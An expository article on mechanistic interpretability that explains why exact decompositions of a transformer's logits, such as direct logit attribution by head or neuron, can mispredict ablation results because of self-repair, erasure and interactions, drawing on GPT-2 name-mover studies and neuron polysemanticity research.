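# When a mathematically exact decomposition of a model is not an explanation of it

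## What an exact decomposition is, and what an explanation adds

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. This is difficult even though nothing about the network is hidden. Anyone with the file of weights can compute every intermediate number for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will but still had to work out how the larger system behaves. Researchers lack a shorter account, in terms a person can follow, that gets the network's behaviour right.

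A natural way to start explaining a model's output is to divide it into shares and assign each share to a part of the model. Researchers have split models by layer, by attention head, by neuron and in several other ways. Many of these splits are exact, meaning that the shares add up to the model's real output, apart from rounding error. But many exact splits, though they look complete, lead to wrong predictions about what the model would do if someone changed or removed one of the parts, which is the first thing most people would ask.

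### From text to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some tokens, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

Between the text and the scores, the model keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector begins as an embedding, a list the model learned for that token during training. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After any layer, it is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

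Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains parallel attention heads, each of which gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds its result to the stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things.

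The model normalises the stream's vector, rescaling it to a standard size, before each layer takes it in and again before computing the final scores. A common form of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides every coordinate by σ, the root mean square of all the coordinates, and multiplies the result by a learned gain. The unembedding matrix holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit measures how strongly the rescaled vector points along that token's direction.

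McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this out for a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. In slightly simplified form:

logit(t) = (1/σ) × (c₁·uₜ + c₂·uₜ + … + cₙ·uₜ)

Each c is one contribution to the final stream (the embedding, or the output of a layer, head or neuron), and uₜ is the direction for token t with the learned gain folded in. Every part gets a share of the logit, and the shares add up to the whole logit. However, the logit is a plain sum only while σ stays at the value it had on that input. σ depends on the whole final vector, so changing one part changes σ and therefore every other part's share.

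### Why adding up proves so little

In general terms, an exact decomposition of a model f is a list of parts whose sum equals the model's output on every input x under study:

f(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + cₙ(x)

It is easy to write a model's output as an exact sum of parts c₁, c₂, and so on. If we add any quantity g(x), such as the number of commas in the prompt, to c₁ and subtract it from c₂, the sum stays the same, but those two parts now depend on the number of commas, whether or not anything in the network does. We can even choose all but one of the parts arbitrarily and set the last to whatever remains. The fact that a list of parts adds up to the output is therefore no evidence for that list over any other that also does.

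The decompositions in actual use follow the model's architecture, and a head's output is a vector the network computes. This rules out most arbitrary decompositions, but many remain. One can divide the same model by layer, by head or by neuron, and can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream without changing any output.

The additive form is also not unique to networks with residual connections. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated technical note, points out that a plain feed-forward network fits the same formula if the last layer is given a weight of 1 and every earlier layer a weight of 0. The note then considers an experimenter who adds a vector v to the stream halfway up a transformer. Every layer after that point receives a different input and computes a different output, so the later stream is not the old sum plus v.

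Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that any output of any network has what they call a straightforward explanation, which is the full trace of the computation from input x to output y. The trace omits nothing and formally proves that f(x) = y, but for a model with billions of parameters it runs to billions of steps. They do not count it as a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

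### Changing a part to see what happens

To find out what a part of a model does, researchers change it during a run and look at the model's output. Removing the part's contribution this way is called ablation, and the result can depend heavily on what replaces that contribution. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. This is easy to do, but zero has no special status inside a network, and the later layers may never have received a vector of zeros in training. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation substitutes its output on another input.

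Mean and resample ablation delete only some of what a part carries, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. They delete what varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant. If every prompt is an English sentence, mean-ablating a head keeps whatever the head contributes for English text in general.

Activation patching gives the experimenter tighter control because it replaces a part's value with the value from a second input that differs in a known way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts that deal with the landmark, while using activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out the parts that deal with the language. A part can matter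 a great deal in one of these experiments and not at all in the other, and neither result extends to prompts of a different kind.

The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose a "clean" prompt produces the behaviour and a "corrupted" one does not. Copying a part's clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that part is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying its corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show with toy circuits that these tests can give different answers. If the behaviour requires both A and B, restoring A alone does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, corrupting A alone does not remove the behaviour, because B still produces it. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that redundant parts therefore look unimportant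 when removed one at a time, even though removing both does large damage. Some of the effect is then an interaction between the two parts and cannot be assigned to either one alone.

### Three parts that add up to 2

A very small model shows how an exact sum and an ablation can come apart. It has three parts. A writes 3. B writes minus whatever A wrote. C writes 2. The output is

3 − 3 + 2 = 2

The decomposition is exact, and A's term, 3, is the largest positive one. But if we set A to zero, B has nothing to cancel and writes 0, C still writes 2, and the output stays at 2.

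Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The direct effect of changing a part is the change in the output when every other part keeps its value. Setting A to zero while holding B at −3 lowers the output from 2 to −1, so the direct effect is −3. The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream can change too, and here it is 0. McGrath and colleagues define both effects in the standard notation of causal inference. They show that a part's share of the logit, with σ held fixed, corresponds to the direct effect of removing it, while an ordinary ablation measures the total effect. An exact sum of this sort lists direct effects, but it is often misread as a list of total effects.

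The problem is worse because quantities can be moved between terms without changing the sum. Moving 3 from A's term to B's, for example, changes the list to 0, 0 and 2. Here is how well each list works as a forecast, compared with the plain statement of what B does.

| Set to zero | Actual output | Forecast from 3, −3, 2 | Forecast from 0, 0, 2 | Forecast from "B writes minus A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
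| A | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each list gets one removal wrong. The account that gets all four right includes the fact that B's output depends on A's, which neither list contains.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model much like this one and call the pattern erasure. They pair it with self-repair, in which a later part contributes nothing unless the earlier part is missing, and then supplies what the earlier part would have. In self-repair, the earlier part accounts for the entire output in the intact model's sum, but as with erasure, ablating it doesn't change the output.

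The erasure in the toy example also occurs in real networks. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer transformer in which six third-layer heads write out the negative of about 90% of what one first-layer head had added. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head's share of the logits favours "bottom" over "top", which suggests that the head helped to work out the answer. Janiak and colleagues then fed the head 300 samples of unrelated text and kept the rest of the setup the same. Its share still favoured "bottom", so the head was not using the prompt. They note that this is one head in one small model.

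Compensation is often only partial. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head whose direct effect on the correct token's logit is 0.5. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 0.3. Some of that 0.3 can come from σ alone, with no other head or neuron involved.

### What an explanation has to get right

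The table above amounts to a test: use the account to forecast the result of an intervention, then run the intervention. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs, build a definition on this idea. They call an attribution (an assignment of scores to parts) faithful with respect to a particular model, a particular family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, provided it meets two conditions. One is agreement. For every intervention in the family, the change in the logit that the attribution predicts, worked out without running the altered model, must come within ξ of the change that actually occurs:

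|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The other condition is validity. The interventions must be ones that training prepared the model for. Otherwise, the result may show only how the network behaves in a state it has never been in.

Agreement depends heavily on the family. For example, with a tolerance of zero, the list 3, −3, 2 agrees perfectly if the family is "set B to zero" and "set C to zero", but misses by 3 if the family also includes "set A to zero".

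Guide Labs wrote this definition with its own model, Steerling-8B, in mind. That model has a layer of named concepts just before the output, where the contributions add up exactly and no later layer can compensate for an intervention, so agreement is easy to achieve. Validity is harder to achieve in ordinary language models, because they are not trained with their heads set to zero or swapped between prompts. Applied strictly, the validity requirement would disqualify much of the ablation literature. In what follows, agreement is the test, and validity is a question of how far each experiment's intervention pushed the model from the states it normally occupies. By this standard, an account of how a model produces a behaviour is an explanation if it correctly predicts the results of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance.

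*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how much the choice of family matters. Asiaee took a small network that classifies handwritten digits and made simplified versions of it, each keeping only some of the 512 units in one hidden layer. He then swapped hidden values between pairs of images, in both the original and the simplified version, and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, one version with 256 units agreed with the original 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, the same version agreed 69% of the time, and none of the twelve versions reached 90%. How disagreement was scored also mattered at the 50% setting, but not at the milder ones. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that faithfulness is relative to the metric and inputs an interpreter has chosen.

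Passing such a test does not prove that an account is correct. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a result by Makelov and colleagues in which patching a set of directions changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway rather than the one that normally carries the feature. Still, an account that passes the test is better supported than one that fails it.

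*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) separates two tests of explanations in words. Reconstruction checks how well one can rebuild an activation from its explanation, while intervention alters the activation and checks the model's response. Exactness concerns reconstruction. The paper's example describes an internal state as firing on words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. In the limiting case, the claim about bad news adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the score is the same whether the claim is true or false. An exact decomposition gets a perfect reconstruction score by definition, so the score cannot count in its favour.

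The Guide Labs definition concerns whether the numbers are right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an account of how the network works. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level (about the network itself, not the software around it), ontic (referring to things that really exist in the network), causal-mechanistic (giving a continuous chain from cause to effect), and falsifiable. The claim "B writes minus whatever A wrote" gives a cause and its effect, and it is easy to test by setting A to 7 and checking whether B writes −7. The equation 3 − 3 + 2 = 2 records one run, so no later experiment could count against it.

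Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. The layer-by-layer criterion alone is too permissive, because a perfect copy of the network would satisfy it and explain nothing. Their separate requirement that an explanation compress what it explains excludes the copy, and they accept that the right degree of compression depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation.

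### What exactness is good for

The terms of an exact decomposition add up to the model's output. If ten heads supply four fifths of a logit, the other terms supply the rest, and a researcher can look for it there. An approximate decomposition might leave that fifth out of its terms, and the missing part could include the behaviour the researcher cares about. Exactness also exposes arithmetical mistakes. If someone forgets the embedding or uses σ from the wrong input, the total will not match the model's output.

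The decomposition is most useful together with ablation. The logit is a sum of shares both before and after the intervention, so, apart from the effect of σ, any change in the logit must come from changes in the parts' shares. In the three-part model, setting A to zero moves A's term from 3 to 0 and B's from −3 to 0, and comparing the two sums identifies B as the other part that changed. McGrath and colleagues applied this method to their Chinchilla model, in one example ablating attention layer 18 and recomputing every layer's share. The share of attention layer 20 grew, those of the other attention layers barely changed, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's score lowered it less. The ablation alone would have shown only how much the logit dropped, and a single exact sum would not have shown that layer 20 could compensate for the loss of layer 18.

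## Splitting the output by attention head

Direct logit attribution is the usual way to divide a transformer's output among its attention heads. It gives each head a score for how much the head's own output raised or lowered the logit of a chosen token. The calculation needs only one run of the model, so researchers who want to know which heads produced an answer often start with it. The scores add up exactly, but they are much less reliable for predicting the effect of removing a head.

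### How a head gets its share

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the final residual stream at the last token of a prompt is

z = e + (a₁ + … + a₁₄₄) + (m₁ + … + m₁₂)

where e is the embedding, each a is the output of one head and each m is the output of one MLP. The logit formula given earlier divides this sum by σ and takes its product with uₜ, token t's direction. Each vector in z has its own term, and the share of head i is

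shareᵢ(t) = (1/σ) × aᵢ·uₜ

GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average coordinate from every coordinate, and the model adds some constant biases, but the output can still be written as an exact sum.

Researchers often decompose the difference between two tokens' logits instead of a single logit. To compare "Mary" with "John", they replace uₜ with the direction for "Mary" minus the direction for "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, leaving each head's contribution to favoring "Mary" over "John".

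These shares use the value of σ from the original run. If removing a head changes it to σ′, then even with every other head and MLP held still the logit becomes

(σ/σ′) × (logit − share)

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's share is 0.5, and removing the head lowers σ by about 2%, so that σ/σ′ is 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5, or 14.79. It has fallen by 0.21, less than half the head's share, because the smaller σ scales up the remaining terms. The discrepancy is smaller for a margin. If the margin is 3 and the head's share is again 0.5, the new margin is 1.02 × 2.5, or 2.55, a fall of 0.45.

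Changes of this kind are common. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of the small model Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where its share was largest. σ fell on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. The output of a head with a large share tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. Across several models, they estimate that the change in σ alone restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call this figure directional rather than precise.

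Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 small. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed σ, and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the share of the logit attributed to that head. The two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true change. They then fine-tuned the model to run with a constant in place of σ. This made the model slightly less accurate but reduced the discrepancy to zero.

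### The heads that supply "Mary"

The best-known test of a split by heads uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

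Wang and colleagues looked for the heads responsible with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They took each head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names, substituted it into the original run, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other attention head. Three heads stood out as supporting the right name: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). All three attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When the researchers passed names through these heads' weights, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads "name movers". Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the copied name's logit.

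The name movers only copy a name, and other heads direct them to the right one. Wang and colleagues found that earlier heads detect the repeated "John" and that four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers' attention away from it. Half of the 26 heads in their final circuit work by changing what other heads attend to or copy. Such a head can be essential and still have almost no share of the margin when the output is split by head, because what it writes affects later heads and need not point toward any name.

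MLPs can hide a head's role in the same way. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies why language models write wrong signs in mathematics, reports late heads in a Gemma model whose direct share was zero. Ablating them still changed the model's preference between the signs, because they acted through later MLPs. Wang and colleagues' path patching would allow for such an effect, since their paths to the logits could run through MLPs.

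More surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name. They picked out the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers.

### Repair is common but irregular

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. That explanation is at best incomplete, because McGrath and colleagues found similar repair in their Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. For most layers and prompts, the ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's share of it, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of input. In the middle of the network, where the effect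 was strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The size of the repair was also sometimes predictable from the lost share. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the repair there came from MLPs suppressing the top token less. If repair always followed such a line, an analyst could keep the head split and multiply each share by a correction factor.

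Rushing and Nanda's results rule that out for single heads. They ablated one head at a time on ordinary text, including a million tokens of training data for the model Pythia-1B. Repair occurred in every model family they tried, but the amount varied between heads and, for the same head, between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original share, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large shares, there was no clear correlation between the share and the effect of ablation. In the last MLP layer, they found that a few neurons often did much of the repair, and that these neurons differed between prompts.

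### Heads that cancel earlier heads

Some of what looks like repair is cancellation that stops. Janiak and colleagues traced one case closely in GELU-4L, the four-layer model in which six heads remove the output of an earlier one. To follow the first-layer head's output b through the network, they computed how much of it was present in the residual stream a at each later point:

(a·b) / ‖b‖²

A value of 1 means the stream contains all of b, and 0 means it contains none. The value reached about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. After the third layer's attention heads, it was 0.12.

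The third-layer heads might write the opposite vector regardless of what the earlier head does, so this alone would not prove that they were responding to it. Janiak and colleagues therefore subtracted the earlier head's output from what the third-layer heads take in and copy, and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The value after the third layer's heads was now 0.91. They estimated that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depended on the heads receiving the earlier head's output.

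Direct logit attribution lists the writer and the erasers as separate contributors with opposite signs. On ordinary text, the first head's share of the margin between the model's top two tokens correlated at −0.70 with the part of the erasers' share that depended on it, and the erasers cancelled about 61% of it on average. A reader who sees only the first head's positive share could easily mistake it for evidence about the prompt. The cupboard prompt described earlier was one of four that Janiak and colleagues chose to produce this mistake, and the result was the same on the other three. Four other heads with large shares lost much of them when fed unrelated text in the same way. The attribution was therefore misleading for one head and reasonable for the other four, and the sum alone doesn't show this difference.

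Partial cancellation is also widespread in models much larger than GELU-4L. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with a typical cosine similarity between −0.15 and −0.3 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Varying the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. These results concern whole layers and the whole stream, so they do not give the error in any one head's logit share. But they suggest that taking logit shares at face value may be less misleading in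 GPT-2, which much of this research uses, than in most models, at least in the earlier layers.

### Eleven heads that do not add up

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller set of removals for the name movers and their backups, with heads set to zero one at a time and in groups. On its prompts, the intact model's margin was 2.57. The three name movers had a combined share of 2.52 and the eight backups 0.57, while the remaining heads had a negative combined share. The results can be compared with two forecasts, one based on the shares and one that sums the effects of removing each head alone.

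| Heads removed | Fall forecast from shares | Fall forecast by adding single removals | Actual fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 3.09 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The shares overstate every fall, by a factor of nine in the first row. They imply that the model would favour the wrong name without the eleven heads, but it keeps about half its margin. Adding up the effects of removing each head on its own predicts the fall well for the name movers alone and tolerably for the backups alone, but misses half of it when both groups are removed. The same sum is roughly right for a random set of eleven heads, so the failure comes from how these particular heads depend on each other, and not simply from removing eleven at once. The missing 0.63 is an interaction, and there are measures designed to describe such remainders.

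Removing the name movers raised the backups' combined share from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The combined share of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.17, so heads that nobody had labelled as backups contributed slightly more to the repair than the labelled ones. Some of the 1.17 gain probably came from erasure stopping. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their share grew, head 10.7, which normally pushes the copied name down, repeatedly appeared in the top eight.

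A head's growing share does not prove that the answer depends on it, so they also tried to stop the backups from compensating. When they removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the margin fell by a further 0.57. In another test, they kept the normalisation scale σ fixed, and the backups still showed about 80% of their increase in importance, so changes in σ explain little of that increase.

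Backups like these are hard to find by testing heads one at a time in the intact model. Gong and colleagues construct an example with two units, one a perfect backup and the other irrelevant. The backup supplies the answer only when the main path fails. While the main path works, both units have the same activation, and removing either one or slightly changing its activation doesn't affect the output, so no score computed from these measurements can distinguish them.

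Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures how much the model's output changes when each candidate head is removed, first from the intact model and then from the model without its name movers. A head's score is the increase from the first measurement to the second. A randomly chosen documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time by this score, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation and 67% for the best attribution method they tried on the intact model. When they first removed three other heads instead of the name movers, matched for depth and for the size of the disturbance, the figure dropped to about 40%, worse than chance. Ranking heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers did almost as well as conditional co-ablation, at 93%. But removing the heads selected this way, along with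 the name movers, reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups less well.

### How far the head split can be trusted

Direct logit attribution takes little compute and often points to the right heads. Gong and colleagues, for example, selected heads that attend to the right name and whose weights copy names, then took the three with the largest shares in the intact model. This picked out exactly the three name movers without any ablation.

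Other recent studies have inferred heads' roles from their logit shares and then checked them by ablation. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a transformer that fills in Sudoku grids. Judging by the logit shares, one head lowered the scores of digits already present in a group of columns. Replacing that head's output with its average changed the target logits by 1.43 and the control logits by −0.17. A second head, which covered rows, gave a similar result.

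But a large share does not by itself show that a head matters for the task. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so researchers can split its share further by where in the text it came from. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks heads by how much of their contribution to the answer comes from the passage that contains it. Replacing the top-ranked heads' outputs with average values sharply reduced the models' scores on a test of finding information in long texts. Doing the same to heads with equally large contributions from elsewhere in the text did no more harm than doing it to random heads.

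Self-repair is also less of a problem for finding important heads than for measuring their effects. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a large error in the estimates will often leave the same heads at the top. Heads near the cutoff can still be wrongly included or left out. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by their shares to choose which ones to test, and states that it does not assume the shares decompose the true effect of an intervention. It then ablates or patches the chosen heads together in one run.

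Path patching can find heads that work through other heads, which splitting the output misses. Wang and colleagues used it to get from three name movers to a circuit of 26 heads. With every other head replaced by its average, that circuit kept 87% of the model's margin. They also required the circuit and the full model to respond alike when the same heads were removed from both. This held for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, compared with an original margin of 3.56. A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's normal behaviour well and still give badly wrong predictions of what happens when some sets of heads are removed.

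Joint ablation can reveal backups, but the analyst has to choose which heads to remove together. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and larger sets are far more numerous. Conditional co-ablation avoids this search by starting from a set the analyst already suspects, and needs only 283 further runs over the prompts to test the 141 remaining heads. Direct logit attribution is a reasonable way to find that starting set. It also helps identify the backups afterwards. Ranking heads by how much their shares grew once the name movers were removed separated out the backups slightly better than conditional co-ablation did, at 97%. That comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the shares, because Wang and colleagues had used a similar measure to identify the backups originally.

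The evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. Across three other mechanisms and the name movers, all in GPT-2 small, the new score's average rank correlation with directly measured repair was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads it selected along with a known set did more damage than removing random heads with that set, but on average an existing gradient-based score computed from the intact model did about as well. The list of heads is incomplete even in GPT-2 small, since the model still chose the right name on 71% of the prompts with all three name movers and all eight documented backups removed. Some of the remaining effect may be spread over many heads, each contributing too little to stand out.

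## Splitting a layer by neuron

Splitting the output by attention head leaves each MLP layer's contribution whole, even though MLPs did much of the self-repair that made the head shares unreliable. That contribution also splits exactly, into one term per neuron. On some tasks, a few hundred neurons account for nearly all of a model's behaviour. But a neuron's term can be correct even if no one can say what the neuron represents, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

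### One term per neuron

Each neuron has an input vector k, which determines what it responds to, and an output vector v, which it adds to the residual stream when it is active. In a simple MLP, the activation of neuron i and the output of the whole layer are

hᵢ = φ(kᵢ·x + bᵢ)

MLP(x) = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Here x is the normalised residual stream, bᵢ is a constant and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Some models also add a constant vector. Llama models compute each activation by multiplying two responses to x, but the sum has the same form. Neuron i's share of token t's logit is (1/σ) × hᵢ × (vᵢ·uₜ).

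This split is better than the split by head for predicting the effect of removing components. All the neurons in a layer take the same input and work in parallel, so removing one doesn't affect the others. Setting any group of them to zero therefore changes the layer's output by exactly the sum of their terms, though later layers can still compensate for the change. The terms don't describe when each neuron becomes active or what later layers do with its output.

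One could also split the layer's output by coordinate. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates and the layer has 14,336 neurons. Both sums are exact, but the neurons are special because φ acts on each one separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). What the layer computes therefore depends on which axes φ acts along.

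The coordinates of the layer's output have no such status, because the layer adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers read the stream through weight matrices that could absorb a rotation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, therefore describe the neurons as a privileged basis, a set of directions that the architecture encourages features to line up with. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this, and other factors may lead a network to represent features along different directions.

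### Three features in two neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In a made-up case with two neurons and three kinds of text, neuron 1 raises the logit of "salt" by 2 when active, and neuron 2 lowers it by 2 when active.

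| Text | Neuron 1 activation | Neuron 2 activation | Neuron 1's share of "salt" | Neuron 2's share of "salt" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| French | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Contract | 1 | 1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

A later layer can distinguish all three. ReLU(h₁ − h₂) equals 1 for recipes and 0 for the other two, ReLU(h₂ − h₁) does the same for French, and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) for contracts. The two neurons therefore carry three features without error, as long as only one feature is present at a time. A recipe written in French would produce (1, 1), and the later layer would misclassify it as a contract. Superposition causes more errors the more often features occur together.

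Every number in the table is correct. Neuron 1 adds 2 to the logit of "salt" in the middle of a contract, but contracts have nothing to do with salt, and neuron 2 cancels the effect. The best available name for neuron 1 is "recipes or contracts". Ablation doesn't make its role any clearer, because setting neuron 1 to zero on a contract turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), the pattern for French. The later layer then loses the information that the text is a contract and also gets false information that it is French.

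Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, produced a similar case in a small language model. They trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and let only the eight most active neurons fire on each token. They then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons typically accounted for 80% of the dense layer's associated activity. About 150 sparse neurons were needed to account for 80% of a dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron did four unrelated jobs, including promoting body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon".

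The figure of 150 is less informative than it looks, because fitting eight times as many neurons into the layer, with each spread over 20, already gives 160. The spread over only 20 is more interesting, because it means the features were neither confined to single neurons nor spread evenly across the layer. The experiment shows that compression can make neurons polysemantic, but not how much of the polysemanticity in large models arises this way.

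### What neuron 221 seemed to mean

The easiest way to guess a neuron's meaning is to look at the text that activates it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that this method can be badly misleading. BERT is an early transformer from Google that places a marker in front of each sentence, and researchers often use the final vector at that marker as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues called each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron and looked for the sentences that produced its highest values.

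The top sentences for neuron 221 from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Those from novels described characters pulling objects out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have given the neuron a neat but misleading label. Across four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

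They traced the illusion partly to the collections, which occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. Similar sentences also sit close together in that space, so the sentences at the extreme end of almost any direction are likely to have something in common. Some directions had a more general meaning, in that certain words became steadily more or less common along them in all four collections. But a reader could not reliably identify these directions from their top ten sentences.

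This is weaker evidence against MLP neurons than the word "neuron" suggests, because Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of a layer's final output, not the hidden units where φ acts. They also tested random directions, and annotators found patterns in those about as often. Both annotators saw a pattern in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 20 of 25 for neurons and 4 of 29 for sentences picked at random. This is roughly what we would expect if the output's coordinates are not privileged. The warning about top examples still applies to any unit, but it concerns only labels, because the study didn't intervene on the model.

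### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues did intervene, and their results are much more favourable to neurons. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four subject-verb agreement tasks. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". A harder prompt is "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" rather than "managers". The score is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

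For each task, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to this margin on 300 pairs of prompts, which differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as a circuit, mean-ablated all the others, and measured the margin on 40 new pairs. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two separate units. Their measure of success is

faithfulness = (circuit's margin − baseline) / (full model's margin − baseline)

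where the baseline is the margin with every unit averaged. If the full margin is 4, the baseline is 0 and the circuit's margin is 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same fraction, but with the circuit averaged and everything else left alone. It should be close to 0, because a circuit that contains everything relevant leaves nothing behind that can do the task.

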